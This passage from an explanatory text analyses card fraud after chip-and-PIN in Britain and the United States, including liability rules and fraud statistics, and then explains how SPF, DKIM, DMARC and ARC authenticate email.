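| Card not present | 150.8 | 183.2 | 212.7 | 290.5 | 328.4 | 226.9 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit | 129.7 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 144.3 | 169.8 | 47.6 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen | 114.4 | 89.0 | 68.5 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 44.4 | 109.8 |
| Stolen in the post | 72.9 | 40.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Identity theft | 36.9 | 30.5 | 31.9 | 34.1 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 54.0 |
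| Total | 504.8 | 439.4 | 427.0 | 535.2 | 609.9 | 365.4 | 594.9 |
| Share of spending | 0.141% | – | 0.095% | – | 0.12% | – | 0.057% |

The rollout at first increased the theft of cards in the post, because banks were mailing millions of new ones. Losses from these thefts rose by 62% in 2004, according to Pinsent Masons, then fell by 45% in 2005 as banks mailed fewer cards.

That complicates APACS's claim about the 2005 results. Total losses fell by 13%, the first fall in a decade, and APACS spokeswoman Sandra Quinn called this "cast-iron proof that chip and PIN is doing its job", Pinsent Masons reported. Counterfeit losses and losses on cards stolen in the post each fell by £32.9 million that year, but part of the fall in postal theft losses came from the end of a problem that the rollout had caused.

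Losses in British shops are better evidence, because the new terminals were in shops. These losses fell by £146.7 million between 2004 and 2006, according to Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls*. Electronic Payments International reports a 67% fall by 2009, so the improvement lasted.

Whether that justified spending £1.1 billion depends on how much fraud there would have been otherwise. A saving of £146.7 million a year would take seven and a half years to recover the cost, even if none of the fraud had moved elsewhere. Actual losses in 2005 were about £360 million below APACS's forecast of £800 million, and a yearly saving of that size would recover the cost in about three years. But APACS was promoting chip and PIN, and nobody could test its forecast once the change had gone ahead.

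### Fraud abroad

Total losses then rose to a record in 2007 and rose again in 2008. Counterfeiting, the fraud that chips were best able to stop, grew by 72% between 2006 and 2008 because most of the counterfeit cards were now being used outside Britain.

According to American Banker, losses from counterfeit British cards abroad rose from £23.8 million in 2004 to £113.2 million in 2007. Subtracting these from the totals in the table shows that counterfeit fraud inside Britain fell by 71%, from about £106 million to £31 million. Chip and PIN was working well in Britain even though total counterfeit fraud rose.

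Gangs copied the stripes in Britain, often at petrol stations, and recorded the PINs with small cameras or altered keypads. They sent the data to accomplices in other countries, who put it on striped cards and withdrew cash from machines that did not check the chip. In 2006 thieves took more than £1 million from the accounts of Shell customers after tampering with terminals at its petrol stations. Requiring customers to use a PIN in shops probably made this easier, because altered shop terminals could now collect PINs that people had previously typed only at cash machines.

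Criminals could use the copies in many places. At the end of 2007, 22% of cash machines in Europe, and 53% of those in Italy, could not read chips. The United States, whose banks then had no plans to adopt chips, had overtaken France as the top foreign location for fraud on British cards.

Fraud abroad fell after more of these machines became able to read chips. In July 2008 Visa extended its liability shift to cash machines in Europe, so owners of machines that could not read chips risked having to pay for the fraud. Losses abroad on British cards fell 59%, from £230.1 million in 2008 to £93.9 million in 2010. Banks were also getting better at spotting suspicious payments, so the new rule does not explain the whole drop. But the size of the drop supports the view that much of this fraud had depended on machines that read only the stripe.

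### Fraud online

The evidence that chip and PIN also displaced fraud to card-not-present payments is weaker. People often point out that losses on these payments more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. But the losses had already grown by 24% in 2004, before most shops had the terminals, and they grew more slowly as PINs were taking over, by 21% in 2005 and 16% in 2006. Growth jumped to 37% in 2007 and then dropped to 13% in 2008, so if chip and PIN pushed thieves online, it did so with a delay.

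Online shopping was also growing fast. From 2001 to 2008, card-not-present losses rose by 243%, while online sales rose by 524%, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009). APACS offered this comparison as context for the rising losses. It makes the banks' record look slightly better than it was, because the losses include phone and mail orders and the sales figure does not. It seems likely that online fraud would have grown a good deal without chip and PIN, and that chip and PIN added to it.

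By 2025, card-not-present fraud made up 71% of all losses on British cards. Many banks now send the customer a one-time passcode to confirm an online payment, and criminals respond by tricking people into reading it out. UK Finance thinks the passcodes have still helped reduce the average loss per case, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million.

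Losses from counterfeit cards have fallen 97% since 2008. UK Finance attributes this to chips in Britain and their later adoption in other countries, which eventually included the United States. Total card fraud in 2025 was close to the 2008 record in pounds, but people were spending about twice as much on their cards, so the rate had fallen from 12 basis points of spending to 5.7.

Losses on lost and stolen cards have more than doubled since 2010. One likely reason is contactless payment, which lets a customer tap the card, usually without a PIN for small amounts. Contactless fraud cost £46.8 million in 2025. The banks gave up some of the PIN's protection in return for shorter queues, which may well have been sensible at this level of fraud.

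The newest figures do not separate cards from other accounts. In the first half of 2026, losses from fraud that the account holder had not authorised fell by 2% to £343.5 million, and the number of cases fell by 17%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to send the money, rose by 22% to £316 million. A PIN or passcode can't stop this fraud, because the real account holder makes the payment.

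### Who has to prove what

Customers who signed for card payments had much the same protection against forgery as people who wrote cheques, and an expert could examine the slip later. A PIN leaves nothing to examine, so if the bank's computer recorded that the correct PIN had been entered, the bank could say that the customer had made the payment or been careless with the number. The customer would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

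In *Security Protocols and Evidence*, Murdoch and Anderson, two computer scientists then at Cambridge, objected that the bank's records can be wrong if the protocol has a flaw, a terminal logs a payment made by another method as chip and PIN, or a dishonest employee issues a second card. The bank may also have deleted the data that would settle the matter.

In 2010, researchers showed that a thief could pay with a stolen card without knowing its PIN, because the card and the terminal could record different methods of checking the customer. The terminal would report that the PIN was correct. A record of a correct PIN was therefore no longer conclusive, although it might still be right in most cases. Criminals in France later used a more sophisticated version of the attack.

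A thief stole another customer's card in Turkey and used it there. The customer was refused a refund because the shop had wrongly reported the payment as PIN-verified. He obtained the receipt, which showed that the thief had signed, but few victims could expect to find such a document. In the Job case, a dispute over cash withdrawals in 2006, the evidence included a printout of raw computer codes that an ordinary customer could not check.

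Murdoch and Anderson thought that poor evidence hurt banks as well as customers, because banks may refund people who lie about payments they made themselves. They proposed that each card keep a separate log for use in disputes, and that independent experts appointed by the regulator review how banks investigate. Their broader argument was that banks have less reason to fix a payment system they design if they can pass its failures on to customers. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *EMV*, Murdoch also judged chip and PIN no safer for customers than chip and signature.

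The banks replied that customers were no worse off. "Nothing changes for the consumer," APACS said in 2006, because the Banking Code, the industry's own rules on treating customers, still protected them from card fraud. In 2011 the head of a police unit funded by the banks said that innocent victims should not lose any money. But when a customer disputes a PIN payment, the bank is the first to decide whether the customer is telling the truth, and therefore who counts as innocent.

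Murdoch and Anderson cited the British Crime Survey of 2008/09, in which 44% of card fraud victims had not got all their money back. This is hard to reconcile with the banks' assurances. But the survey covered every kind of card fraud, so it cannot show how many of these victims lost money because of a disputed PIN.

In 2005, while Britain was rolling out chip and PIN, a draft of the EU's Payment Services Directive provided that a bank's record that someone had used the card and PIN "shall not, of itself, be sufficient" to show that the customer authorised the payment. The version passed in 2007 changed this to "shall in itself not necessarily be sufficient". The draft would have required the bank to bring further evidence every time, whereas the final wording allows a court to decide that the record is enough in a particular case.

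Murdoch and Anderson connected the change with a submission Barclays made to the EU in 2002. The bank's contracts treated its records as conclusive except for obvious errors, and it did not want the law to weaken those terms. The submission shows what one large bank wanted, but it came three years before the draft, so it does not establish who had the wording changed. British law already favoured such records to some extent. Under an 1879 act, courts accept a copy of an entry in a bank's books as evidence of the transaction unless someone disproves it.

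More recently, UK Finance (2026) has said that the law protects victims of unauthorised fraud and that banks refund almost all cases. UK Finance (2025) put the share of cases fully refunded above 98%. That is far better than the 2008/09 survey suggests, but the two figures may not count the same people. UK Finance counts cases that its members have confirmed as fraud, which presumably excludes customers whose banks decided that they made the payments themselves.

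## Chip cards in the United States

American shops became liable for counterfeit card fraud on 1 October 2015, almost eleven years after British ones. Visa, MasterCard, American Express and Discover, whose networks carry card payments between shops and banks, announced the change in 2011 and 2012 and imposed it through their contracts, though no law required it. Most shops had chip terminals within four years. But on debit payments over networks such as Visa and MasterCard, counterfeit fraud was as common in 2021 as in 2015.

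### Why the change came late

Many British terminals approved payments without contacting the bank, so the card had to carry its own proof that it was genuine. American terminals normally contacted the bank during the sale, so the bank could refuse a card reported stolen. *Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012) linked this difference to the two countries' fraud rates. In 2004 fraud came to 0.14% of spending on British cards and an estimated 0.05% on American ones, so American banks had less to gain from chips.

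The law professors Cooper and Zywicki argue in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction* that waiting to adopt chips was therefore efficient. Their argument fits 2004 better than 2010, when the American fraud rate had risen to 0.09% and passed the British rate for the first time. Foreign banks also bore some of the losses from waiting. The US share of overseas fraud on British cards rose from 14% in 2005 to 23% in 2010, and American banks had no reason to count those losses when they decided whether chips were worth the money.

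The first American chip cards were for travellers. The United Nations Federal Credit Union began issuing them in October 2010, mainly because many of its members lived abroad, where some parking and ticket machines no longer took magnetic-stripe cards. When King published his paper in January 2012, no American shop accepted chip payments.

Visa's 2011 plan combined a reward with a penalty. From October 2012, merchants that took at least 75% of their payments on chip-enabled terminals could skip an annual data-security check, which cost the largest merchants about $225,000. From October 2015, merchants without the terminals would have to cover counterfeit fraud. The other networks chose the same date. In 2012, banks, networks and merchants set up the EMV Migration Forum to coordinate the work.

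### The liability rule

Before the liability shift, the bank that issued a card generally covered fraud in shops. Afterwards, who covered it depended on whether the bank had put a chip in the card and whether the shop could read the chip.

| Who pays for a counterfeit card | Shop has a chip terminal | Shop has no chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank has issued a chip card** | Bank | Shop |
| **Bank has issued only a striped card** | Bank | Bank |

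Only the top right-hand case was new. According to Mondaq's *EMV Liability Shift Update*, it arose when a thief copied a chip card's magnetic stripe onto a counterfeit card and a shop swiped the counterfeit on a terminal that could not read chips.

The rule did much to solve the problem of who should go first. A bank gained by issuing chip cards even if hardly any shops could read them, because it could then pass counterfeit losses to the shops that couldn't. Once many customers carried chip cards, those shops had a reason to buy chip terminals.

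### What the rule cost shops

A bank recovers the money through a chargeback. The customer reports a payment she did not make, the bank decides that the shop is liable, and the company that processes the shop's payments takes the money out of the shop's account. The shop can dispute the chargeback.

*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) is a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. It uses chargeback and sales totals from several processors to compare the year to September 2014 with the year to September 2016, the first year under the new rule. Its main samples cover Visa and MasterCard payments that relied on a signature instead of a PIN.

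Shops' fraud losses on these payments, when made in person, rose from 1.02 to 6.88 basis points. In the second year, shops lost 9.24 basis points on stripe payments and 0.02 on chip payments. The overall fraud rate on stripe payments had not risen, so most of the increase came from losses shifting from banks to shops. Petrol stations' losses rose from 1.31 to 5.28 basis points even though the rule did not yet apply to fuel pumps, which suggests that thieves were using copied cards there more often.

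The samples came from partly different processors and covered a little over 20% of such payments in the first year and about 30% in the second. Some of the increase could therefore reflect a different mix of shops, but that alone is unlikely to explain an increase this large. Chip transactions also made up 26% of in-person spending in the second sample, close to the national figure of 27%.

Suppose a shop has in-person sales of $2 million a year. If every customer swipes a magnetic stripe and the fraud loss rate is 9 basis points, the shop loses $2,000,000 × 0.0009 = $1,800 a year. If every customer uses a chip and the rate is 0.02 basis points, it loses $2,000,000 × 0.000002 = $4 a year.

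The $4 excludes most fraud on chip payments, because banks generally bore those losses. Hayashi and colleagues cite Federal Reserve estimates that total fraud in 2016, whoever bore the loss, was 16.0 basis points on in-person credit card payments by stripe and 12.2 on those by chip. If all the shop's customers used credit cards, that would be $3,200 of fraud a year with stripes and $2,440 with chips. Total fraud would be about a quarter lower with chips, while the shop's own losses would be more than 99% lower.

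Merchants with more to lose adopted chip payments faster. Department stores lost 0.25% of the value of magnetic-stripe payments and already took 32% of their in-person sales by chip. Restaurants lost 0.03%, or about $600 on sales of $2 million, and took only 13% by chip.

### Missed deadlines

Most retailers, processors and card issuers missed the October 2015 liability shift date, according to eWeek's *EMV Liability Shift Still Leaves Missing Pieces*. At the end of 2016, Visa counted 1.81 million merchant locations that accepted chips, 39% of the total. Britain had chip terminals in most of its shops within about the same time after its own liability shift, but it had far fewer terminals to replace. Worldpay's *How to navigate the EMV liability shift* puts the number of American points of sale at well over 10 million.

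A shop that had bought a chip terminal remained liable for counterfeit fraud until the terminal passed a certification test. Small and medium-sized shops often waited longest, perhaps because processors served their largest customers first. From July 2016 Visa stopped banks from charging counterfeit payments of less than $25 back to shops, and from October it made banks absorb the losses on an account after ten fraudulent payments.

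Debit cards also had to comply with Regulation II, a federal rule that requires every debit card to work on at least two unrelated networks. The EMV chip standard belonged to the large card companies and did not at first support this. Visa and MasterCard began licensing the necessary technology to the smaller debit networks for free in February 2014, which left 20 months to put it into cards and terminals.

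The card networks all shifted liability for counterfeit cards, but only MasterCard, American Express and Discover also shifted it for lost and stolen ones. If a thief used a stolen chip-and-PIN card in a shop whose terminal could read the chip but had no PIN pad, the shop could be liable under MasterCard's rules but not under Visa's.

Fuel pumps were expensive to replace, and the card networks postponed the deadline for them twice. It moved from October 2017 to October 2020 (American Banker, *Gas stations get reprieve on EMV deadline from Visa*), and then to April 2021. NACS, the trade body for convenience and fuel retailers, had asked for the second delay, citing the pandemic (Blom, 2020, *Card Firms Postpone EMV Deadline*).

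### Who paid the $8.65 billion

*What you will pay for a more secure credit card* (Dean, 2015) cites an estimate of $8.65 billion for the total cost of the rollout. Banks paid for new cards and shops for new terminals, but the estimate does not show how much each side spent. Dean argued that shops bore the cost and would pass it on to customers through higher prices, while most of the benefit went to banks. In some other countries, card companies had cut shops' transaction fees to encourage them to buy terminals, but Dean saw no sign of that in the United States.

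Dean expected chips to save between $342 million and $797 million a year in in-store fraud. At that rate, the rollout would take 11 to 25 years to pay for itself, even if no fraud moved online. He wrote on the day of the liability shift, so these were forecasts based on other countries' results.

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* shows that banks' share of debit card fraud losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, while merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9% and cardholders' share from less than 2% to 21.8%. The chip rule explains only part of this shift. Online shopping also grew, and merchants usually pay for online fraud. Cardholders bear most of the losses on prepaid cards, where fraud is especially common.

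### Counterfeit fraud after the rollout

Hayashi and colleagues expected merchants' losses to fall as more of them bought chip terminals. On their figures, merchants that took 90% of their sales by chip would lose less than 1 basis point on average. By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person payments on credit cards and ordinary debit cards used chips, up from under 5% in 2015. But in 2021 merchants lost 7.9 basis points on in-person debit payments over the signature networks.

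That loss rate comes from Hayashi (2025), *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, also for the Kansas City Fed. She used surveys that the Federal Reserve sends every two years to larger debit card issuers, whose cards account for more than two thirds of debit spending, excluding prepaid cards. She separated networks such as Visa and MasterCard, which traditionally asked debit customers for a signature, from smaller ones such as STAR and NYCE. The smaller networks grew out of cash machines and traditionally ask for a PIN. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) added the figures for 2023.

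| In-person debit fraud, basis points | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature networks: counterfeit | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Signature networks: lost or stolen | 1.6 | – | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Signature networks: all in-person fraud | – | 10.1 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| PIN networks: counterfeit | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| PIN networks: lost or stolen | 1.1 | 1.6 | about 1.6 | about 2.2 |
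| PIN networks: all in-person fraud | – | 6.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was around 0.1 basis points in 2021. Hayashi attributes the American figure partly to thieves who were still copying stripes. They put the copied data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and a terminal that can't read the chip may let the customer swipe instead. The bank generally bears the loss on such a payment, so the shop has little reason to refuse it. Fuel pumps may also have contributed, since their owners faced no penalty for accepting copied stripes until April 2021.

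Hayashi had to estimate how much of the surveyed banks' debit spending took place in shops, because the Federal Reserve does not publish it. She assumed the same split as for the whole industry. She also counted all fraud on lost and stolen cards as in-person fraud, though some of it may have happened online. Her estimate of 9.1 basis points may be too high. By a rough calculation, if all this fraud went through the remaining tenth or so of payments that used a stripe, thieves were taking about 90 basis points, or nearly 1%, of the money spent that way. But a similar error in every year would barely change the trend, which shows no lasting fall.

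Visa (2018), by contrast, announced that counterfeit fraud had dropped by 76% between the last quarters of 2015 and 2017 at merchants that had completed the upgrade. It counted only locations where chips handled 75% of in-person spending. If a thief moved from one of these shops to one that still swiped cards, the figure would include the fall in fraud at the first shop but not the rise at the second.

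Some evidence suggests that thieves did this. NACS's *Chip Cards Reduce Fraud for Some Retailers* reports that fraud rose by 11.4% at five large victims of fraud that had not adopted chips, while it fell at five that had. Five shops is a small sample, but Visa also reported a gap nationally at the end of 2016, when fraud had fallen by 52% at merchants with chip terminals and by 14% at all merchants.

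Fraud moving between shops cannot explain the whole difference, because the fall at all merchants later grew. Visa (2019) put it at 62% between September 2015 and March 2019. Visa's figures include credit cards, while Hayashi's cover only debit, and they end two years before hers peak. Both sets show a fall in the first years, so they are compatible if counterfeit fraud on debit cards later returned through the stripe. This seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has published comparable figures for credit cards since 2016.

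Since copied stripes still worked in shops, thieves had less reason to move online. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration*, Hayashi (2025) found that card-not-present fraud (online, phone and postal) on debit cards rose gradually, without the surge seen in many other countries. Broader Federal Reserve estimates show a sharper rise between 2015 and 2016, from 15.5 to 18.7 basis points on credit cards and from 14.7 to 17.8 on debit cards, so some fraud probably did move, especially on credit cards. By 2023, card-not-present fraud made up 54% of debit fraud losses and counterfeiting made up 17.5%.

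### Chip without PIN

Someone who steals a British chip card normally needs its PIN to make a large purchase. American banks issued most chip credit cards for use with a signature instead of a PIN, and in 2018 the card networks stopped requiring the signature. A stolen American credit card therefore works in a shop until the bank blocks it. Debit cards have PINs, but the customer enters one only if the network handling the payment requires it.

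A chip alone does not prevent fraud on lost and stolen debit cards. On the signature networks, this fraud tripled from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.8 in 2023.

Cooper and Zywicki defended the decision to leave out the PIN. They expected phone payments such as Apple Pay to replace it soon, which would have made PIN equipment a poor investment. They also thought large merchants wanted PINs mainly for the lower fees on PIN debit payments, since a shop with a chip terminal already did not have to pay for fraud on stolen cards.

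The point about fees now applies to only part of the market. In 2023, on debit cards whose fees federal rules cap, merchants' banks paid issuers an average of 24 cents per payment on PIN networks and 22 cents on signature networks. On other debit cards, which come mostly from smaller banks, the averages were 27 cents on PIN networks and 62 cents on signature networks.

A PIN can also prevent counterfeit fraud, although Cooper and Zywicki treat stolen cards as the only fraud it prevents. Someone who copies a card's magnetic stripe does not get the PIN unless he also records the customer typing it. That may be one reason why counterfeit fraud is so much lower on the PIN networks. But the networks may also handle different kinds of purchase, and some PIN networks let customers make small payments without a PIN, so comparing the networks cannot isolate the PIN's effect.

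Even so, the gap gives a rough idea of how much fraud PINs might prevent. In 2023, all in-person fraud on ordinary debit cards was 9.1 basis points higher on the signature networks than on the PIN networks, or about three cents on the average in-person debit purchase of $37. Whether it would be worth asking every customer for a PIN depends on how much shops and customers mind a few more seconds at the till, and on how many sales shops would lose when people forget their PINs.

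## Email standards, 2003 to 2016

The card networks could make American shops pay for fraud committed with copied cards because shops had to accept the networks' rules to take cards at all. No company can set rules for all of email, because anyone can run a mail server. When forged email became a serious problem in the early 2000s, fixing it depended on engineers agreeing on a method and many organisations choosing to use it.

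Much of the forged mail was ordinary spam, but some was phishing, in which a criminal imitates a bank or shop to get people's passwords and account details. Engineers proposed several similar ways to stop the forgery, including Hadmut Danisch's RMX and Gordon Fecyk's DMP. Under both, the owner of a domain would publish which servers could send its mail. Kitterman names both as forerunners of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which Meng Weng Wong and others developed from the same idea.

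### The standards group of 2004

In 2004 the IETF set up a working group, MARID, to agree on one way for domain owners to name their authorised servers. Microsoft's candidate, Sender ID, had the most prominent support at first, but Microsoft had applied for patents that might cover it and would not give details. According to Virus Bulletin's *IETF rejects Sender ID* (2004), most of the group thought they could not ignore the patent claims, and the group decided not to make Sender ID a compulsory part of the standard.

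Microsoft offered a free licence, but developers had to sign it, and Internet News' *Sender ID Still Making Tracks* reports that critics objected to its limits on passing the rights on. Requiring each developer to sign with Microsoft conflicts with open-source licences, which let anyone who receives a program pass it on without further permission (Cover Pages, 2004). In *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID* (2004), the Apache Software Foundation, whose programs included the spam filter SpamAssassin, told the group on 2 September that it could not use the standard. The Debian project, which produces a free operating system, also refused.

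The working group faced other obstacles besides patents. eWeek's *Internet Task Force Shuts Down Anti-Spam Working Group* describes continuing arguments between supporters of rival methods, and another company claimed "Sender ID" as a trademark. The IETF closed the group on 22 September 2004. Hardie (2004), an IETF area director, wrote that people would do better to gather experience by deploying the methods.

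John Levine, an email specialist, thought the group had been arguing without evidence. He said in Internet News' *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group* that nobody had really tried SPF or Sender ID, and that with a system as large as email "you've really got to try it out to see where it breaks".

The supporters of each method then went ahead separately. SPF appeared as an experimental specification in 2006. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (2007) described a signing method by Allman, Callas and colleagues, who worked for Sendmail, PGP, Yahoo and Cisco.

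### SPF: a list of servers

SPF uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory where computers look up internet names. The owner of a domain controls its entries there, so a list of servers published under a bank's domain normally comes from the bank.

Suppose Park Bank, from the cheque examples, owns the domain park.example and sends mail from two servers. Its SPF record could look like this:

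```
park.example.  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.1 ip4:192.0.2.129 -all"
```

The two groups of numbers are the servers' internet addresses, and "-all" means no other server may use the domain. An owner who is unsure of the list can write "~all" instead, meaning other servers are probably not authorised. A domain that sends no mail can use "v=spf1 -all" as its whole record.

When a message arrives, the receiving server takes the domain from the hidden return address that mail servers exchange. It looks up that domain's SPF record and checks whether it lists the server delivering the message. If the server is listed, the message passes. If not, the receiver may reject it, but the standard does not require this.

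Forwarded mail can fail the SPF check. If a university forwards a bank's email to a graduate and keeps the original return address, the message reaches the final receiver from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list. SPF also works only for whole domains, so it cannot stop one employee from using a colleague's address if both send through the same server.

### DKIM: a signature on the message

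DKIM puts a digital signature on the message itself. The bank's mail server holds the secret key, and the bank publishes the matching public key in the DNS:

```
brisbane._domainkey.park.example.  TXT  "v=DKIM1; p=MIGfMA0GCSqGSI..."
```

The long string after "p=" is the public key, shortened here. "Brisbane" is a selector, a label that lets one domain have several keys. It comes from an example in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), the revised version of the standard.

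Before sending a message, the bank's server makes a fingerprint of the text and signs it together with chosen header lines, such as From, Subject and Date. It adds the signature to the message in a line that most readers never see:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=park.example; s=brisbane;
    h=From:To:Subject:Date; bh=...; b=...
```

The receiver finds the signing domain after "d=" and the selector after "s=", and uses them to look up the key. It then makes its own fingerprint of the text, compares it with the one after "bh=", and checks the signature after "b=". If someone has changed the text or a signed line on the way, the check fails.

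DKIM needs no certificates from an outside body to confirm whose key it is, because the receiver gets the key directly from the domain's own DNS records. This made signing easy to adopt, but someone who can falsify DNS answers can defeat the check. Signatures usually survive plain forwarding because it leaves the signed parts unchanged.

### The unprotected From line

A forger could pass both SPF and DKIM and still show a bank's address in the From line. SPF checks the return address, which most people never see. DKIM shows that some domain signed the message, but that domain need not match the one in the From line. Crocker and colleagues deliberately let the two domains differ so that, for example, a newsletter company could sign mail it sends for others.

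A thief could register thief.example, publish an SPF record for his own server and sign his mail with his own DKIM key. If he then wrote notices@park.example in the From line, the message would pass SPF and DKIM, because both checks would confirm that it came from thief.example.

The bank also had no general way to tell receivers how to treat mail that failed authentication, so they were as uncertain as Bob was about Alice's unsigned messages.

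### DMARC: matching, policy and reports

DMARC deals with both problems by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the domain in the From line, which is called domain alignment. A message needs only one aligned pass. Kucherawy and Zwicky (2015), who edited the first formal DMARC specification, chose the From line because every valid message has one and readers look there to see who wrote to them.

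The bank publishes a third record:

```
_dmarc.park.example.  TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@park.example"
```

The "p=" part is the bank's policy for messages that fail. "None" expresses no preference. With "quarantine", the bank asks receivers to treat the message as suspicious, which often means putting it in the spam folder. "Reject" means the bank considers the use of its name invalid. These are requests, and each receiver still decides what to do with the message.

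By default the match is relaxed, so a signature from news.park.example counts for park.example because both belong to the same organisation. A domain owner can demand an exact match, but Herr and Levine write that nearly all owners find the relaxed version sufficient. Under relaxed matching, however, anyone who gains control of one subdomain can send mail that passes in the name of the whole organisation.

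The bank uses the "rua=" part to request reports from receivers. Receivers that take part should send a summary at least once a day, showing which servers have sent mail in the bank's name and whether it passed. The bank can use the summaries to find mistakes in its own systems as well as forgeries. It can also ask for details of individual failed messages, but most receivers refuse because the details may reveal private mail.

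DMARC protects only the exact domain. A thief can still register a similar name, such as park-bank.example, and pass every check with it. He can also write "Park Bank" as the sender's name in front of his own address, which will fool people who look only at the name.

### Three messages

The three records above are enough to show how the checks work together on three messages. In the first, Park Bank tells a customer that her statement is ready. In the second, a thief sends the same notice with a link to a false website. The third is from Carol, who works in the bank's fraud department and posts a question to a mailing list about cheque fraud. A mailing list is an address that sends a copy of each message to every subscriber.

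| | Bank's notice | Thief's forgery | Carol's post, through the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| From line | notices@park.example | notices@park.example | carol@park.example |
| Return address | park.example | thief.example | list.example |
| SPF | Passes for park.example | Passes for thief.example | Passes for list.example |
| DKIM | Passes for park.example | Passes for thief.example | Bank's signature fails, list's own passes |
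| Domain alignment | Yes | No | No |
| DMARC | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The bank's notice comes from a listed server with an intact signature, and every domain matches.

The thief passes SPF and DKIM with his own domain but fails DMARC, because thief.example does not match park.example. If he put park.example in the return address as well, SPF would fail because his server is not on the bank's list. He cannot make a DKIM signature for park.example without the bank's secret key. A receiver that follows the bank's policy rejects the message.

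Carol's message left the bank with a valid signature. The list server then put its own domain in the return address so that failed deliveries would come back to the list. As a result, SPF passed for the list's domain instead of the bank's. The server also added the list's name to the subject line and an unsubscribe note at the bottom, which broke the bank's signature. The list signed the new version, but only as list.example.

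A receiver that looks only at the DMARC result therefore can't distinguish Carol's message from the forgery. If the list had left the text and subject unchanged, the bank's signature would have survived and the message would have passed. When a list does change them, the receiver needs some other reason to accept the message, such as list.example's record of running honest lists for years.

### From private agreements to a public standard

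Before DMARC existed, some companies protected the From line through private arrangements with mail providers. As Kucherawy and Zwicky describe them, the sender told the provider how to treat messages that failed authentication, and the provider reported back on what it received. PayPal, a frequent target of phishing, made such arrangements with Yahoo and Google.

The arrangements generally worked, but each sender and mail provider had to coordinate by hand. A thousand senders and a hundred providers would need 100,000 agreements to cover every pair. With DMARC, each sender publishes a record that any provider can read.

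An industry group that included PayPal, Google and Yahoo made DMARC public in 2012. Its formal specification followed in March 2015, but 2012 is the better date for a usable standard because the largest providers implemented DMARC before the specification came out. Levine (2014) reports in *Yahoo breaks every mailing list in the world including the IETF's* that Gmail, Microsoft's Hotmail and Outlook, Comcast and Yahoo had all done so by April 2014.

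That did much to solve the problem of who should go first. These companies ran so many mailboxes that a bank could block forgeries to many of its customers at once by publishing a strict policy, even if no other bank had done so. In the terms of Ozment and Schechter's model, a few early adopters had raised the benefit for everyone else.

### Yahoo and the mailing lists

Kucherawy and Zwicky wrote that DMARC was particularly for transactional mail, such as receipts and bank notices. Companies usually send these straight to the customer, so little can go wrong in transit. In April 2014 Yahoo applied a "reject" policy to yahoo.com, the domain in its ordinary users' addresses. Many of those users posted to mailing lists.

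Yahoo users' posts to mailing lists now failed in the same way as Carol's. The lists sent out copies with yahoo.com in the From line, and providers that followed Yahoo's policy refused them.

The refusals then harmed other subscribers. List software commonly removes an address after repeated failed deliveries, on the assumption that the mailbox no longer exists. Levine pointed out that Gmail and Hotmail users would first miss posts from Yahoo users and could then lose their own subscriptions, although they had done nothing wrong.

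Levine reported the problem on 7 April. Two days later, in a message to other North American network operators, Simes (2014) confirmed it on several lists he ran. He collected the affected addresses from his error logs, wrote to their owners and began holding posts from all Yahoo addresses for review. Levine complained in the same discussion that Yahoo had given list operators no warning and so no chance to prepare.

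Herrin (2014) was less troubled because he expected list software to start replacing the author's address in the From line with the list's own, which would make the domains match again. List software did start doing this. Some lists use one address for every post, while others create a separate one for each author, so that bob@example.com becomes something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example.

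The lists work again, but their readers no longer see the author's real address in the From line. DMARC was supposed to make that line reliable, but it has made the line less informative for mail from lists.

The list operators, not Yahoo, had to change their software and deal with the complaints. Yahoo's users gained some protection from forgers who used their addresses. It is hard to judge whether this was worth the damage without knowing how much forged mail the policy stopped. But Yahoo could have reduced the damage by announcing the change in advance.

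In September 2016 the IETF published a full account of how DMARC interferes with mailing lists and forwarding. In the current standard, Herr and Levine write that domains whose users might post to lists should not publish "reject", and that receivers must not refuse a message because of that policy alone. If receivers know nothing else about the message, they must treat it as if the domain owner had requested "quarantine". Herr and Levine acknowledge that few receivers make allowances for mail from lists and that their advice is unlikely to change this.

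### ARC

Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), published in 2019, was an attempt to let mailing lists keep the author's address. A list server that uses ARC checks each message on arrival and records the results in a new header line. It then makes its changes, signs the changed message, and adds another signature, called a seal, over the recorded results. Each later server that uses ARC adds its own numbered set of results and signatures.

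With ARC, Carol's message would still fail DMARC at the final receiver, but it would carry a record, sealed by list.example, that it had passed when it reached the list. The receiver could accept the message on that basis.

A thief can run his own server, invent a record that a forged message passed its checks, and seal that record correctly. The seal proves who wrote the record but not that it is true, so each receiver must decide which lists to trust. A large, well-known list will probably earn that trust more easily than a small club with its own server.

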